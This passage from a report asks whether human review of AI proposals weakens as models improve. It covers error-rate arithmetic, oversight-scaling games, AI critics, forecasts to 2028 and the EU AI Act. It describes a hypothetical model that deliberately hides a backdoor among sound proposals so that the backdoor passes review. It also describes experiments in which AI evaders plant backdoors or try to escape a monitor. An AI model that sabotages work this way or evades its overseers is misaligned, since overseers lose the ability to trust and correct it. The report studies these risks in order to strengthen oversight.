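An increase in the number of proposals can cancel the remaining gain. If proposals triple, as pull requests did at the company that asked its engineers to double their output, there will be 3,000 instead of 1,000. With the threshold still at 1, the number of bad proposals approved rises from 16 to about 19, even though each proposal is safer than before.

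The calculation also treats all bad proposals as equally harmful. If the remaining mistakes are more than 2.6 times as damaging as the old ones, total harm rises even if volume doesn't grow. This could easily happen if better models stop making small slips but take on larger tasks, where mistakes do more damage.

Deliberate errors are the most serious exception, because a falling error rate is reassuring only if the model isn't choosing its errors. A model sabotaging a project would choose when to do it and would write that proposal to pass review. If it hid one backdoor (a secret way into a system) among 10,000 sound proposals, its record would look excellent. A reviewer's experience with honest mistakes would be little help in estimating the chance of catching the backdoor.

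An organisation may not notice that its check has weakened, because it sees only the errors that someone catches. At the starting point in the table, 100 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, and reviewers catch 84 of them. In the third scenario, only 20 are bad, and reviewers catch 14 and miss six. If 100 were still bad and reviewers caught 14, they would miss 86, but the organisation's records would look the same.

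People can also misjudge their own reviews. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw AI agents. They tested the code and looked at its output, but did not run the checks that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied widely. The agents did not need to be persuasive for people to miss defects, because the code looked fine to them.

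Long reliance on AI may make the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. It draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moment it fails. Bodkin and colleagues cite some experimental support from Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose randomised experiments found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help came away worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Those developers were learning something new, so the results are weaker evidence about experts who already have the skill.

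Asking people to approve more actions doesn't solve the problem either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. If an automatic filter refers too few actions to the reviewer, it lets dangerous ones through, but if it refers too many, the reviewer starts approving without looking, so the safest rate is in between. This result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, but the drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that testers caught suggests it is reasonable.

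### Oversight as the capability gap grows

The signal-detection model does not say how fast bad proposals will come to look better. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure something similar by having AI models of different strengths play four games. In each, one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to prevent it:

- In Mafia, villagers had to identify a killer hidden among them.
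- In debate, a judge had to choose the right answer after two models argued.
- In the code game, one model hid a backdoor in a program and another looked for it.
- In the wargame, an AI tried to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tried to stop it.

The researchers rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

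P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's score at the game and H the evader's. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then estimated how these scores rise with a model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

Finally, they calculated the chance of successful oversight when the strongest model is 400 points of general ability ahead of the model that developers trust. Developers can cross that gap in steps, with the trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail, because every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, the chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame. These chances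 generally fell further as the overall gap grew.

The 51.7% result in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Debate looks best only because a player who acted at random would almost never win the other games.

In the code result, the evader's score rose faster with general ability than the overseer's did. This is less alarming than it looks, because stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor but no better at hiding one. In debate, the judge's score rose with ability while the debaters' stayed flat, which suggests that improvements in the judge outweigh improvements in the debaters.

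All the players were AI models, and the evaders were following instructions to misbehave. Human reviewers might do better in some ways, since Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. But the method depends on overseers that get stronger at each step, and a person working without AI help doesn't get stronger with each new model. The study supports the claim that oversight gets harder as the gap widens more strongly than it supports a 10% success rate for human reviewers.

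A newer experiment with AI judges supports the same conclusion. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise deceptive behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Half of the records showed honest behaviour. Every ordinary LLM judge became less accurate as the agents became more capable, and asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help.

### The case that sign-off will hold

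The strongest argument for human sign-off is that the person judging a clever advocate's case can have help. A good system would combine an expert, a truthful model, an independent critic and, where possible, a mechanical check. Each would cover some of the others' weaknesses.

Expertise did protect the physicians in the dermatology study, whose accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice. Responsibility may add to that protection, since someone who signs a prescription or a court filing has more to lose than a paid tester. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and followed the machine's errors less.

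Persuasiveness would help reviewers if models reliably argued only for what the evidence supported and disclosed any uncertainty. In the quiz with paid persuaders, Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy about as much as its dishonest ones lowered it. But reviewers can't tell from the argument alone whether a model is reliably honest.

AI critics now find many errors that people miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that every capable system found severe errors more often than mild ones, which is what a reviewer with little time needs. A longer, structured prompt raised one coding agent's detection rate by more than 30 percentage points,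 so some of the available protection requires little more than a better prompt.

A critic can also save reviewers time by reducing the number of invalid solutions they have to review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which AI models propose specific errors in a solution, then check whether each one is real. The system sent human reviewers 46% fewer invalid solutions than having models vote on whole solutions did, and it still let nearly all the valid ones through.

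The scientists who know the work best also rate AI critics highly. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers compared well with the best human reviewer of each paper. They made more factual errors, but their correct comments tended to be more significant and better supported.

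Several weaknesses remain, and they matter most for research. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which were made by deleting information from the paper. Leaving something out is also an advocate's simplest trick. Litvak did not count false alarms either, and reviewers will learn to ignore a critic that raises too many.

Adding AI critics helps less than adding independent ones would, because AI critics make many of the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. The review also describes agents that assessed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation, so they worked better alongside human reviewers than in place of them.

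Models can also accept published results too readily. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked several models about papers with flawed proofs. The best one found some of the flaws with little help and built valid counterexamples. But models also endorsed wrong proofs and defended them with plausible arguments. The economist concluded that finding a deep error usually takes a person who already suspects where it is. Models have improved since that test in the first half of 2026, so this limit may not last.

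Mechanical checking offers the strongest protection, because a proof checker doesn't respond to rhetoric. In the *FormalJudge* experiment, a system that combined language models with formal logic stayed above 90% accuracy however capable the agent was. Even a small model using this method beat much larger judges. The language model still has to extract the facts that the logic combines, so a convincing false record could mislead it. Proof checkers have a similar gap, because they can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone must still confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

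### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities in the table are this report's judgments, not study results. "Weaker check" means that reviewers approve a larger share of the bad proposals from the best models of late 2028 than from the best models of late 2026. The two groups of reviewers are comparable, work without AI help, and take as much time as reviewers do now. The share must rise by at least 0.3 in log-odds, for example from 30% to 37%. For machine-checkable results, the reviewer also has the checker's output.

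"Worse results" means that approved bad proposals make up a larger share of all proposals in real use, where reviewers have whatever AI help is normal by then. Even if that share doesn't grow, the number of approved bad proposals could rise if there are more proposals overall.

| What people approve | Weaker check | Worse results | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 35% | 10% | Swap a dangerous command into ordinary sessions without warning |
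| Plans and code | 75% | 30% | Have developers review known faulty work from both generations of models |
| Clinical or legal advice | 60% | 20% | Give professionals wrong advice from both generations in a randomised trial |
| Research proposals without a quick test | 80% | 50% | Plant fatal flaws in proposals, and carry out a random sample of approved and rejected ones |
| Machine-checkable results | 10% | 5% | Have independent experts check what the accepted statements actually mean |

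For **routine commands**, persuasion can change little, because testers already approved 86% of dangerous commands. The check would count as weaker only if that figure reached about 90%. People will also see fewer requests, because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would extend automatic approval from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps. The few requests that still reach a person may get more attention. Results should improve even if they don't, because the classifier decides most requests and is getting better. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic cut the classifier's miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. The forecast that human checks won't weaken would be wrong if people approved 90% or more in a repeat of the hidden-command test. The forecast that results will improve would be wrong if harmful actions per session rose.

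**Plans and code** leave much more room for argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents will write better plans and code that passes more tests, so the faults that remain will be harder to see. Developers are also handing over larger pieces of work. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the output. Results are more likely to improve than to get worse, because automatic tests and AI critics will improve too. The 75% forecast would be wrong if developers approved no more of the faulty work from 2028 models than from 2026 models.

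The forecast for **clinical and legal advice** is less certain because the evidence conflicts. Physicians resisted wrong advice in one study and followed it in others, and none of the experiments gave lawyers AI advice. Professionals will probably defer more as models improve, but their results are unlikely to get worse because the models will be better. A trial would count against the 60% forecast if professionals adopted wrong advice from newer models no more often than from older ones. To isolate the effect of the argument, the trial should include a group that gets the same wrong answer without reasons.

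**Research proposals without a quick test** are where sign-off is most likely to weaken. Reviewers have little evidence beyond the argument, they disagree with one another, and they may wait years to find out whether they were right. Critics are also weakest at spotting omissions and doubtful interpretations. Better models should propose fewer bad ideas but can produce far more proposals, so results could improve or worsen. Planting flaws in proposals would test reviewers quickly but only partially, since a proposal can have no obvious flaws and still waste money. Carrying out some rejected proposals as well as approved ones would show whether reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. This could provide an answer by 2028 for short computer experiments, but not for most clinical research.

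Arguing better doesn't help a model get **machine-checkable results** past the checker. The remaining risk is that the model proves or tests something slightly different from what the reviewer wanted and describes it persuasively. If independent experts found such mismatches in a growing share of accepted results, both forecasts would be wrong.

None of these tests measures deliberate sabotage well, because sabotage may be too rare to appear in any sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. By that measure, sign-off could fall short even if reviewers did as well as they do now, because a more capable model can do more damage with a single approval.

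### What the law expects of human reviewers

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit harm from high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and override or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

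These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the start date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The start date is August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal, lists Article 14 among the delayed duties.

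Naito points out that the law presumes reviewers can examine what they approve. Article 14 sets no maximum false approval rate, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. A company could therefore train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them a working override button, and still not know how many bad recommendations they accept. The company could find out by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.
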